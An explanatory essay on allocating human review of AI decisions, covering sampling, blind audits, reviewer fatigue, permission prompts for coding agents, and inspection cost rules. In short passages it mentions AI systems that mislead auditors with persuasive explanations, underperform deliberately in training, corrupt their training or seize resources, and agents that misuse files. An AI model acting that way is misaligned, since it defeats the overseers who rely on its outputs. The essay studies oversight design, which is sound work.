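Auditors who want to correct as many errors as possible should choose cases that are likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared several ways to choose which of an AI's answers people review when they can review only 20% of them. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, as it must on average. Ranking the answers by a risk score, based on whether they were consistent with their sources, left about 60% unreviewed. Targeting therefore roughly doubled the number of wrong answers reviewed but still missed most of them.

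A study of bias in hiring found that targeted review had a much larger advantage over random review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested software that scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with characteristics such as sex, race and age set to those of the favoured group. The difference measures how much those characteristics affected the candidate's score. Barach counted a candidate as harmed if the system rejected them but would have advanced them with the characteristics changed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest differences found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions at random.

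| Share of harmed candidates to find | Decisions to review, ranked by the software | Decisions to review, ranked by group membership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 32% |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

Only the first half of the harmed candidates were very easy to find, so a reviewer who stopped after reviewing 5% would have missed nearly half of those harmed.

Barach trained a simple model on American census records rather than data from real job applicants, and treated an income above $50,000 as the equivalent of advancing to the next round. A second test used criminal justice records. Barach acknowledges that the exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring system.

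More fundamentally, the 55% doesn't show how much of the unfairness in a hiring system the software would find, because no person had to judge whether a rejection was unfair. The software ranks decisions by how far the score changes, and the study defines harm by whether the same change reverses a rejection. The software also flags every decision that the change reverses, so reviewing all the flagged decisions, 8% of the total, would have found every harmed candidate by definition. The result is still useful because it shows that large score changes often reverse decisions.

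Another of Barach's results suggests that an audit of only flagged cases would miss a lot. Before any correction, women in the census data advanced at 8% of the rate for men. After Barach reversed every flagged decision, they advanced at 45% of the men's rate, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours are correlated with sex, and the software treated both as legitimate qualifications. If part of the remaining gap is unfair, an auditor who reads only flagged cases won't detect it.

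### Why part of the sample has to be random

The benefits office would face the same difficulty even with a good risk score. Suppose the score flags 500 of the 9,500 low-consequence decisions, and these are three times as likely to be wrong as the average decision. The flagged decisions would contain 30 errors, and the other 160 errors would be among the 9,000 unflagged decisions.

If the office spends all 475 checks on flagged decisions, it will find about 23 errors, three times as many as with a random sample. But it will learn nothing about the 160. If the score doesn't recognise a new type of error, the audit could continue for years without finding an example.

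Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a random review of unflagged cases for this reason, with a separate analysis of the high-risk sample. In their example, an AI drafts a note after a medical appointment and omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. An AI judge whose criteria don't cover follow-up instructions may give the note a good score and so never send the case to a clinician. Adding the criterion may not be enough. In research they cite, judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts.

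They also recommend auditing a random sample of the cases where two judges, or a judge and a clinician, agree, since both may have made the same error.

The office might compromise by checking 175 flagged decisions and 300 random unflagged ones. It would find about eight errors in the first group and four in the second. It must not simply pool them. Doing so would put the overall error rate at 3.3%, because flagged decisions make up 37% of the checks but only 5% of the workload. The correct method is to estimate each group separately and weight it by its size:

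(500 × 6% + 9,000 × 1.8%) ÷ 9,500 ≈ 2%

The compromise makes rare errors harder to find because it leaves fewer random checks. If an unflagged type of error occurs once in 1,000 unflagged decisions, 300 random checks have a 21% chance of finding an example each week, compared with 32% for 475. The random checks are also the only test of whether the sorter put decisions in the right tier.

An audit may also affect work it never samples, if the people doing that work know they could be audited next. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors pick pieces of AI-written research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without AI help. If the staff can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make other researchers study their AI's output more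 carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The same effect is plausible in a benefits office where people approve the AI's decisions, but it depends on staff being unable to predict which files the auditors will choose. Random selection prevents them from predicting this, but they could do so easily if the auditors chose files by a risk score that everybody knew.

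### Hiding the decision from the auditor

Auditors who see the AI's decision can be swayed by it, just as second reviewers can, so Abou Mrad and colleagues say auditors should not see the decision they are auditing.

Seeing the AI's verdict does further harm in an audit, because the errors that auditors miss lower the measured error rate. Suppose a new version of the AI makes twice as many errors but explains them more persuasively. The true error rate rises from 2% to 4%, while the share of errors that auditors miss rises from 20% to 60%. Auditors found errors in 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of the old version's files, and they find errors in 0.04 × 0.4 = 1.6% of the new version's. Because the measured rate is unchanged, the office wrongly concludes that the new version is as good as the old one.

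Auditors avoid this persuasion if they work out the payment themselves, without seeing the AI's figure or explanation. They should also not know whether a file came from the flagged group, since people who expect to find an error look harder for one. Otherwise, the comparison between the two groups would partly reflect how carefully the auditors read each one.

The overall rate of agreement between auditor and AI is a poor summary of the results, even when the audit is blind. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. An AI judge passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. When errors are rare, an auditor can agree with the AI almost every time by approving everything, so an office should report how many known errors its auditors catch.

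### When it is enough to keep correcting the system

A sampled audit lets most errors take effect, so it is adequate only if the organisation can tolerate those errors while it finds and fixes their cause. In 2021, Paul Christiano described when this is true of AI systems in general. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In that situation, only the system's average performance matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

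Christiano argued that when each decision is minor, developers don't have to anticipate every unusual case. The system may perform badly for a while after circumstances change, but its performance recovers as developers keep collecting data on its decisions and retraining it. The total harm in the meantime is small because little is at stake in each decision.

His formal version compares the AI with an *aligned* system, one that does what its developers want. As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the AI's total shortfall should be no more than:

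O(ρk√T)

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining takes account of a decision, and T is the total number of decisions. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The bound grows in proportion to the maximum loss per decision and to the delay, but only with the square root of the number of decisions. If the system makes four times as many decisions, the bound on its total loss doubles, so the bound on its average loss per decision halves.

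In the benefits office, each week's 9,500 decisions can be treated as one large decision. If every one were wrong by £20, the week's loss would be £190,000, which is the value of ρ. With k set to one week and the constant ignored, the bound after a year is £190,000 × √52, or about £1.4 million, an average of £26,000 a week. After four years the average is £13,000. If the office takes four weeks to correct the AI instead of one, the bound and both averages quadruple, just as they would if each error cost four times as much. The office should expect far smaller losses than these, because the bound covers the worst case.

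The argument holds only if someone can recognise an error. Christiano's derivation relies on a perfect measure of how good each decision was, and he considered finding a good enough one the main difficulty. If auditors don't know that a regulation has changed, they will approve decisions that break it, and retraining on their verdicts will teach the AI to keep breaking it.

Correction must also be fast, and the delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem. Auditors may need eight weeks to find an example of the error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, and only then can anyone start work on the cause. At £20 each, 76 errors cost £1,520, which the office can repay. The argument also requires that nothing irreversible happen during those weeks, so it fails for stopped benefits, where one of the first few errors could lead to an eviction. Christiano also worried that AI systems might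 corrupt their own training or take control of resources before anybody could retrain them.

Even when all of this holds, the bound is proven only for "convex" problems, in which a series of small improvements always leads towards the best solution. Training the neural networks behind modern AI is not a convex problem, and Christiano offered only informal reasons to expect a similar result.

Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, build on the argument in a sketch of how a company might show that an AI research agent is safe. Training would bring the share of bad outputs below some limit, and continued training during use would keep it there. The agent would still produce some bad outputs, so they restrict it to a setting where a few can't do much damage. It would work in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and its developers would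 reset the data centre after each period. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, partly because a model might deliberately underperform during training.

Christiano warned that low stakes in each decision don't make the overall situation safe. He imagined a world where any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand what the steps added up to.

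The benefits office could have a mild version of this problem. Suppose the AI gradually asks claimants for more documents. Each request is reasonable, and an auditor who reads the file marks it correct. After two years, the average claimant has to send six documents instead of two, and many give up. A larger sample wouldn't reveal this, because no decision in it is wrong. The office would have to track figures across all claims, such as the average number of documents requested and the share of claims abandoned.

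## How workload changes what reviewers catch

Most of the calculations so far use a fixed miss rate for each reviewer, usually 20%. But a reviewer's actual miss rate depends on how long they spend on each file, how many files they have just approved and how rarely they find an error. An overworked office may have trouble with all three at once, but they are separate causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

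### Time per case

Suppose a reviewer who has not yet noticed an error is equally likely to notice it in each further minute. If 20% of errors remain unnoticed after 10 minutes, then about 45% (√0.2) remain unnoticed after five. An office that doubled its reviewers' files, cutting the time for each from 10 minutes to five, would miss about 4.5 of the 10 wrongly stopped benefits each week instead of two.

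Real reviewers won't follow this curve exactly. Someone who doesn't know that a rule has changed could read the file for an hour and still approve it. Extra time also helps only if reviewers use it to look. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites laboratory research by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which mandatory longer searches did not reduce misses in a difficult task.

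People also look for longer when they expect to find something. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants searched images for a hidden letter. They took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that the letter was absent from an image when 4% of images contained it, and 22.8 seconds when 44% did. So when reviews get faster, a manager can't tell from the timings alone whether the reviewers have become more skilled or have stopped expecting errors.

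### Errors that seldom appear

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

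One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. They may also demand more evidence before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

If the effect carries over to office work, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment. The number of errors that get past review would fall from 16 per 1,000 decisions to 3. If the miss rate had stayed at 16%, it would have fallen to 1.6.

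The effect should be worse for a second reviewer who sees only the files the first reviewer passed. In the benefits office, 2% of decisions to stop a benefit are wrong, but only about 0.4% of those that pass the first review.

Reading a benefits file is different from looking for a gun in an X-ray image, so these percentages may not apply. In both tasks, though, the reader decides when to stop. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance research used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as a benefits file does.

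Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, mostly without success. Some misses are slips, in which people press "absent" too quickly and would correct themselves if they could. Allowing corrections helps in easy searches but not in difficult ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other failed attempts, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at.

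Adding a second searcher has produced mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals in a laboratory mammogram task. An office therefore shouldn't assume that a second reviewer will make up for the misses that occur when errors are rare.

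Changing the question people answer as they search has worked better, at least in the laboratory. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every image, whether or not the target was there. The change greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Becker and colleagues object that an airport screener using this method would pick something out of every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

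A benefits office might avoid that difficulty if reviewers worked out each claimant's income themselves and software compared the figures, as suggested earlier. Reviewers would then produce an answer for every file instead of deciding whether it contained an error. The idea is promising, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Long runs of approvals

Even if errors were common, a reviewer might become careless after approving many harmless requests in a row. AI agents encourage this approval fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as the agent works. One programming task can trigger dozens of requests.

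Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the reviewer tires. The model has four steps:

1. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the person.
3. The person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, each further case lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20%.
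4. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it pass or the tired person approves it.

If ℓ is the number of cases the person has reviewed, their reliability is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 60th case and a 20% chance from the 90th case on. Sending the reviewer more cases prevents some of the guard's mistakes but pushes later cases further back in the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable.

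Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. Of these, 83 counted as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
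| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 50, about 18 of the 83 dangerous actions get through under the safest policy, compared with about 32 when the person sees everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The percentages also depend on batch size. If the same person faced 1,000 actions without a rest, the safest share would presumably be much lower than 72%.

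It is also unclear which actions were dangerous. Turan assigned the labels alone, then had three AI personas label the same actions to see how much judgements differed. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe. Human raters might agree more or less.

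The model also assumes that cases reach the reviewer in a fixed order. If the reviewer could start with the highest-scoring actions, sending every action for review would never be worse than sending only some. The extra cases would go to the end of the queue, where they wouldn't affect earlier reviews, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones. A benefits office could do this by sorting its files every morning, but it would be harder with a coding agent, which can't easily wait for someone to sort its requests.

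### What people approve in practice

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of this coding tool approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The rejection rate for plans may mean that users read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would have done the job differently.

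In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The drop fits Turan's model, but Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything, whereas these testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands while still fresh. Fatigue can therefore explain only a small part of their failures. It may not explain the whole drop either, because testers who clicked without reading probably got through more requests.

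Anthropic used the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or 5%. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

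Evidence from real work covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed AI-written code. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

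Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the AI would approve more of its code but inspect it just as thoroughly. But comments show which faults reviewers mention, not how hard they look. If the AI's code had improved, reviewers making the same effort would have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

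Many practitioners say they don't read every permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate this. About 77% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access. That is a sensible way to ration attention as long as reviewers can tell which requests are dangerous.

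Reviewers often don't catch problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which involved confirmed harm. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 31 of these, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

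In 80 of the 105 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Turan's model doesn't cover this case. Its tired reviewer still catches a fifth of dangerous actions, while someone who has turned off permission requests catches none. We can't estimate how common this is from public reports, because people rarely write about the days when nothing went wrong. But it seems far from rare, since Anthropic's figures show that users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission requests turned off.

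### Fewer prompts and more approvals

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence that people do not answer prompts more carefully when they receive fewer of them, which suggests that fatigue is not the main problem. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task, and Yan counted these as unwanted.

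One group approved or refused every action. Another group saw only the ten actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unwanted ones. The last group began by writing standing rules. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask or could never act.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions prompted per person | Approved when prompted | Unwanted actions that went ahead |
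|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 7.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Saw actions flagged by AI | 10.0 | 7.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 5.7 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts for unwanted actions but approved more of them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them.

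The comparison of approval rates was exploratory and not quite fair to the group with rules. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information weren't prompted about reading messages, so their likely refusals aren't counted in the 66.8%. This can't explain the whole gap, because the group with rules still did worst in the last column, which counts every unwanted action, including those the rules blocked. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result for the share of unwanted actions blocked.

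The group that saw the AI's selection is a cleaner test of whether fewer prompts help, because everyone in it faced the same seven unwanted actions. They received 44% fewer prompts than the people who had to approve every action, but were no more likely to refuse the unwanted ones. So cutting the number of prompts is not enough alone to make people careful. The experiment is much weaker evidence about people who face hundreds of requests a day, since 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

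Some approvals may not have been careless. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which is helpful even if nobody asked for it. Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

### Caps and rotation

None of these studies tested a cap on the number of cases per reviewer, which is the obvious response to fatigue. The argument for a cap therefore relies on Turan's assumed curve and the decline among Anthropic's testers. Neither shows where to set the cap for files that take 10 minutes each.

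A cap need not add review hours. If the benefits office limited each person to 25 files a day, four people could review the 500 stopped benefits in a five-day week, each spending a little over four hours a day. The office would have to train four reviewers instead of two, but they could do other work for the rest of the day. Errors would be just as rare under the cap, and each reviewer would still come across one only about every other day.

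Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI's work, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. They tested neither suggestion. Moving reviewers to a different AI's work might not help much, because in a small subset of their data, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three coding agents.

A long run of approvals is a weak sign of carelessness when the AI is usually right. If 2% of files contain an error, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has a 36% chance of approving all of any given 50 files in a row. For 200 files, the chance is about 2%.

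### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Planted errors can measure the miss rate, but they can also lower it by making errors seem more common. Many countries use planted targets at airports. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

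Wolfe and colleagues found that bursts of frequent targets helped people catch rare ones. Participants searched 1,000 images of bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target, and told participants after each of these images whether they had been right. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one. Later studies found that cervical-cancer screeners and airport staff also improved, but the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

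Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 planted trials with feedback increased the share of real targets that students found without significantly increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

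The benefit didn't extend to targets unlike the planted ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, and every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. In an eye-tracking version where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, students found 75.6% of real targets, up from 68.0%. They looked first at letters that resembled the more common planted target, but didn't examine significantly more letters before giving up. If a benefits office planted only misread incomes, its reviewers might therefore get better at spotting misread incomes but not misapplied rules.

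Checking planted errors also takes time that could go to a second review. Chen and Howe compared planting with second review at equal workload. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each real image, and the time saved went to searching images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and neither experiment showed a convincing improvement in the ability to tell targets from harmless images. The result is tentative because only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, and none were radiologists.

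Keeping reviewers attentive takes far more planted errors than measuring their attention does. Planting five a week would raise the share of wrong decisions among the benefits office's 500 files from 2% to only 3%. Reaching 10% would take about 44 planted files and more than seven extra hours of review. Matching Chen and Howe's 44% would take 375 planted files and about 63 hours, three-quarters of the time a full second review would take.

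### Showing people what they are approving

When requests are hard to understand, people need better information more than rest. For example, fuller permission screens helped in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing the user what an agent did to the files and asking for approval at the end. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts them. It still asks before an agent reads something sensitive, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the separate layer until the final review, where the user would still have to notice them.

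## How to divide a fixed amount of reviewer time

When a benefits office gives one file a second look, it uses time that could have gone to a first look at another file. To divide its reviewers' time sensibly, the office needs to compare how much harm each kind of check prevents.

### All or nothing

Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, gives a rule for factories that buy parts. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of putting things right when a defective part gets into the product. If the factory inspects a share f of its parts, the average cost per part is:

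f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂

This cost is linear in f, so inspecting only some of the parts never costs less than the cheaper of inspecting all or none. The factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if p is smaller.

One of Deming's clients made televisions and tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge had told Deming that he didn't need statistical quality control because he inspected everything. Only one or two circuits in 10,000 were defective. Replacing a bad one at the end of the production line cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits had been bad. The company was spending 30 cents per circuit to avoid an average loss of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in each set, it wasted nearly $18 per television, almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

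The rule gives the opposite answer for transactions in a bank or department store. In Deming's example, checking a transaction costs 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later costs $500 on average. Checking every transaction saves money if more than one in 2,000 is wrong. Staff got at least one in 1,000 wrong, so the business should check them all.

The rule assumes that inspectors find every defect, but Deming warns that someone checking transactions may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, a 25-cent check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = 25 cents, so it breaks even. For critical work, he recommends that two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results. If each gets one transaction in 1,000 wrong, independently, both will get about one in a million wrong, and they will reach the same wrong figure even less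 often. He also tells them to stop at any figure they might misread, since a smudged 7 could mislead them both.

### When the error rate is unknown or drifting

An office can use this rule only if it knows which side of k₁/k₂ its error rate is on. Deming says that "no inspection" is not a rule for people who don't know their error rate. Even a factory that has good reason to stop inspecting should keep looking at some of what arrives and plot the results. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on statistical process control, likewise says that the buyer has to inspect often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

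Sampling is therefore still useful for checking whether the all-or-nothing choice is still right. If the error rate is rising steadily, a chart of small samples will show it approaching the break-even point. Deming also advises factories to keep separate records for each supplier, and an office could do the same for each version of its AI.

The hardest case is an error rate that swings unpredictably from one side of the break-even point to the other, which Deming calls a state of chaos. A bad sample is then evidence that the unread files are bad too, unlike in the stable process of Mood's theorem. Deming suggests either inspecting everything or following rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 doctoral dissertation:

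- If an escaped error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, inspect everything.
- If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, inspect a sample of 200. Accept the rest if the sample is clean, and inspect all of the rest if it contains even one defect.
- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.

Orsini's rules cost considerably less than inspecting everything, but Deming points out that they make the inspectors' workload unpredictable. That is a serious drawback for an office with a fixed number of reviewers, which can't suddenly find the hours to read all the remaining files.

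The costs can be as uncertain as the error rate. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) objects that k₁ and k₂ depend on figures from several departments. The same analyst can get completely different answers by counting slightly different costs. An analyst without good figures may be tempted to overestimate k₂, so inspecting everything tends to become the normal practice. Puntel also notes that a factory must do a lot of inspection to estimate p, and repeat it periodically.

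Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they no longer had to inspect every item. In 1985, Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of these cases, the process never improved enough to make full inspection unnecessary. An office that reviews every decision to stop a benefit shouldn't assume that the AI will eventually improve enough to end full review.

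### The value of a second look

Extending the rule to a second reviewer takes two changes. Reviewers miss some errors, and a second reviewer can add something only by catching an error that the first one missed. If the first reviewer misses a share m of errors, and the second misses a share s of those, the second review pays when:

p × m × (1 − s) × k₂ > k₁

Suppose the benefits office pays £24 an hour for reviewers, so a 10-minute check costs £4. As before, a wrongly stopped benefit does £1,500 of harm on average, and a low-consequence error does £20. The AI is wrong in 2% of decisions, and a reviewer misses 20% of errors.

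| Type of check | Errors caught per 1,000 checks | Harm prevented per £4 check |
|---|---|---|
| First review of a stopped benefit | 16 | £24.00 |
| Second review, reviewers independent | 3.2 | £4.80 |
| Second review, second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed | 1.6 | £2.40 |
| Review of a low-consequence decision | 16 | £0.32 |

The first review of a decision to stop a benefit is easily worth its cost. The second is barely worth it if the reviewers are independent, and not worth it if they tend to miss the same errors, as in the correlation model when r = 0.5. Reading a low-consequence decision costs more than 12 times the harm it directly prevents, so the office should read these decisions only to learn from them.

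These results depend heavily on the average harm being £1,500. If it were £1,000, even an independent second review would prevent only £3.20 of harm for £4. Puntel's objection therefore matters most for the second review, because the other two results would hold even if the costs were far off.

### Two plans for 1,475 reviews

Suppose the office has already hired its reviewers, and they can do 1,475 reviews a week, or about 246 hours of work. The money is spent either way, so whether a review is worth £4 no longer matters. The office has to find the best use for the hours.

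Under Plan A, each of the 500 stopped benefits gets two reviews, and auditors check a random 475 of the 9,500 low-consequence decisions. Under Plan B, each stopped benefit gets one review, and the 500 reviews saved expand the audit to 975 decisions.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of stopped benefits | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reviews of low-consequence decisions | 475 | 975 |
| Wrongly stopped benefits caught, reviewers independent | 9.6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
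| Wrongly stopped benefits caught, second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed | 8.8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Low-consequence errors caught | 7.6 of 190 | 15.6 of 190 |

Plan A catches 1.6 more wrongly stopped benefits than Plan B if the reviewers are independent, and Plan B catches 8 more low-consequence errors. Plan B therefore catches more errors in total, but Plan A prevents more harm if a wrongly stopped benefit is more than 8 ÷ 1.6 = 5 times as bad as a low-consequence error. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed, Plan A catches only 0.8 more wrongly stopped benefits, and each has to be more than 10 times as bad for Plan A to prevent more harm.

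At £1,500 and £20 the ratio is 75, so Plan A prevents more harm in both cases, by about £2,240 a week with independent reviewers and £1,040 with dependent ones. These figures probably favour Plan A a little too much, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they are rarest in the second reviewer's files.

The comparison also leaves out the main purpose of an audit, which is to find causes of error that the office can fix. The office finds them sooner with a larger sample, and we can estimate the value of doing so.

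Suppose a new fault affects one low-consequence decision in 1,000, or 9.5 a week. An audit of 975 files has a 54% chance of finding an example each week, compared with 32% for an audit of 475, so the average wait falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.8. If the office fixes the fault as soon as it finds an example, the larger audit prevents about 12 errors, or £250 of harm. Plan B would have to find about nine new faults of this kind every week to match Plan A, or about four if the reviewers are dependent. The result is similar for rarer faults, because they take longer to find but do less harm each week.

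This argument applies only to the extra 500 checks. The 475 that both plans include are still useful, because an office with no audit might never find the fault, or notice that its sorter was putting stopped benefits in the low tier. It makes sense to first set aside enough random checks to notice new problems within a tolerable time, then use the remaining hours where each review prevents the most harm.

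### How long to look

Both plans give every file 10 minutes, but reviewers could also spend more time on some files than others. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. Lijo argues that studies of the time AI saves often time the work without counting the errors it lets through.

In the model, an AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, with the same chance in each further minute, as in the earlier estimate of time per case. Correcting an error takes R minutes, while an escaped one costs c minutes of somebody's time later. After V minutes without finding anything, the probability that the draft contains an undiscovered error is roughly:

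q × e^(−V/κ)

The chance that another minute of checking finds an error is about 1/κ times the chance that one remains, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should continue while the expected saving is more than one minute, and stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to κ/(c − R). If the AI's error rate is already below that level, checking is expected to take more time than it saves.

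In Lijo's example, the reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and 10 minutes to correct it, and an escaped error costs 10 hours. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%. The best checking time and the resulting share of drafts with an escaped error are:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
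| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

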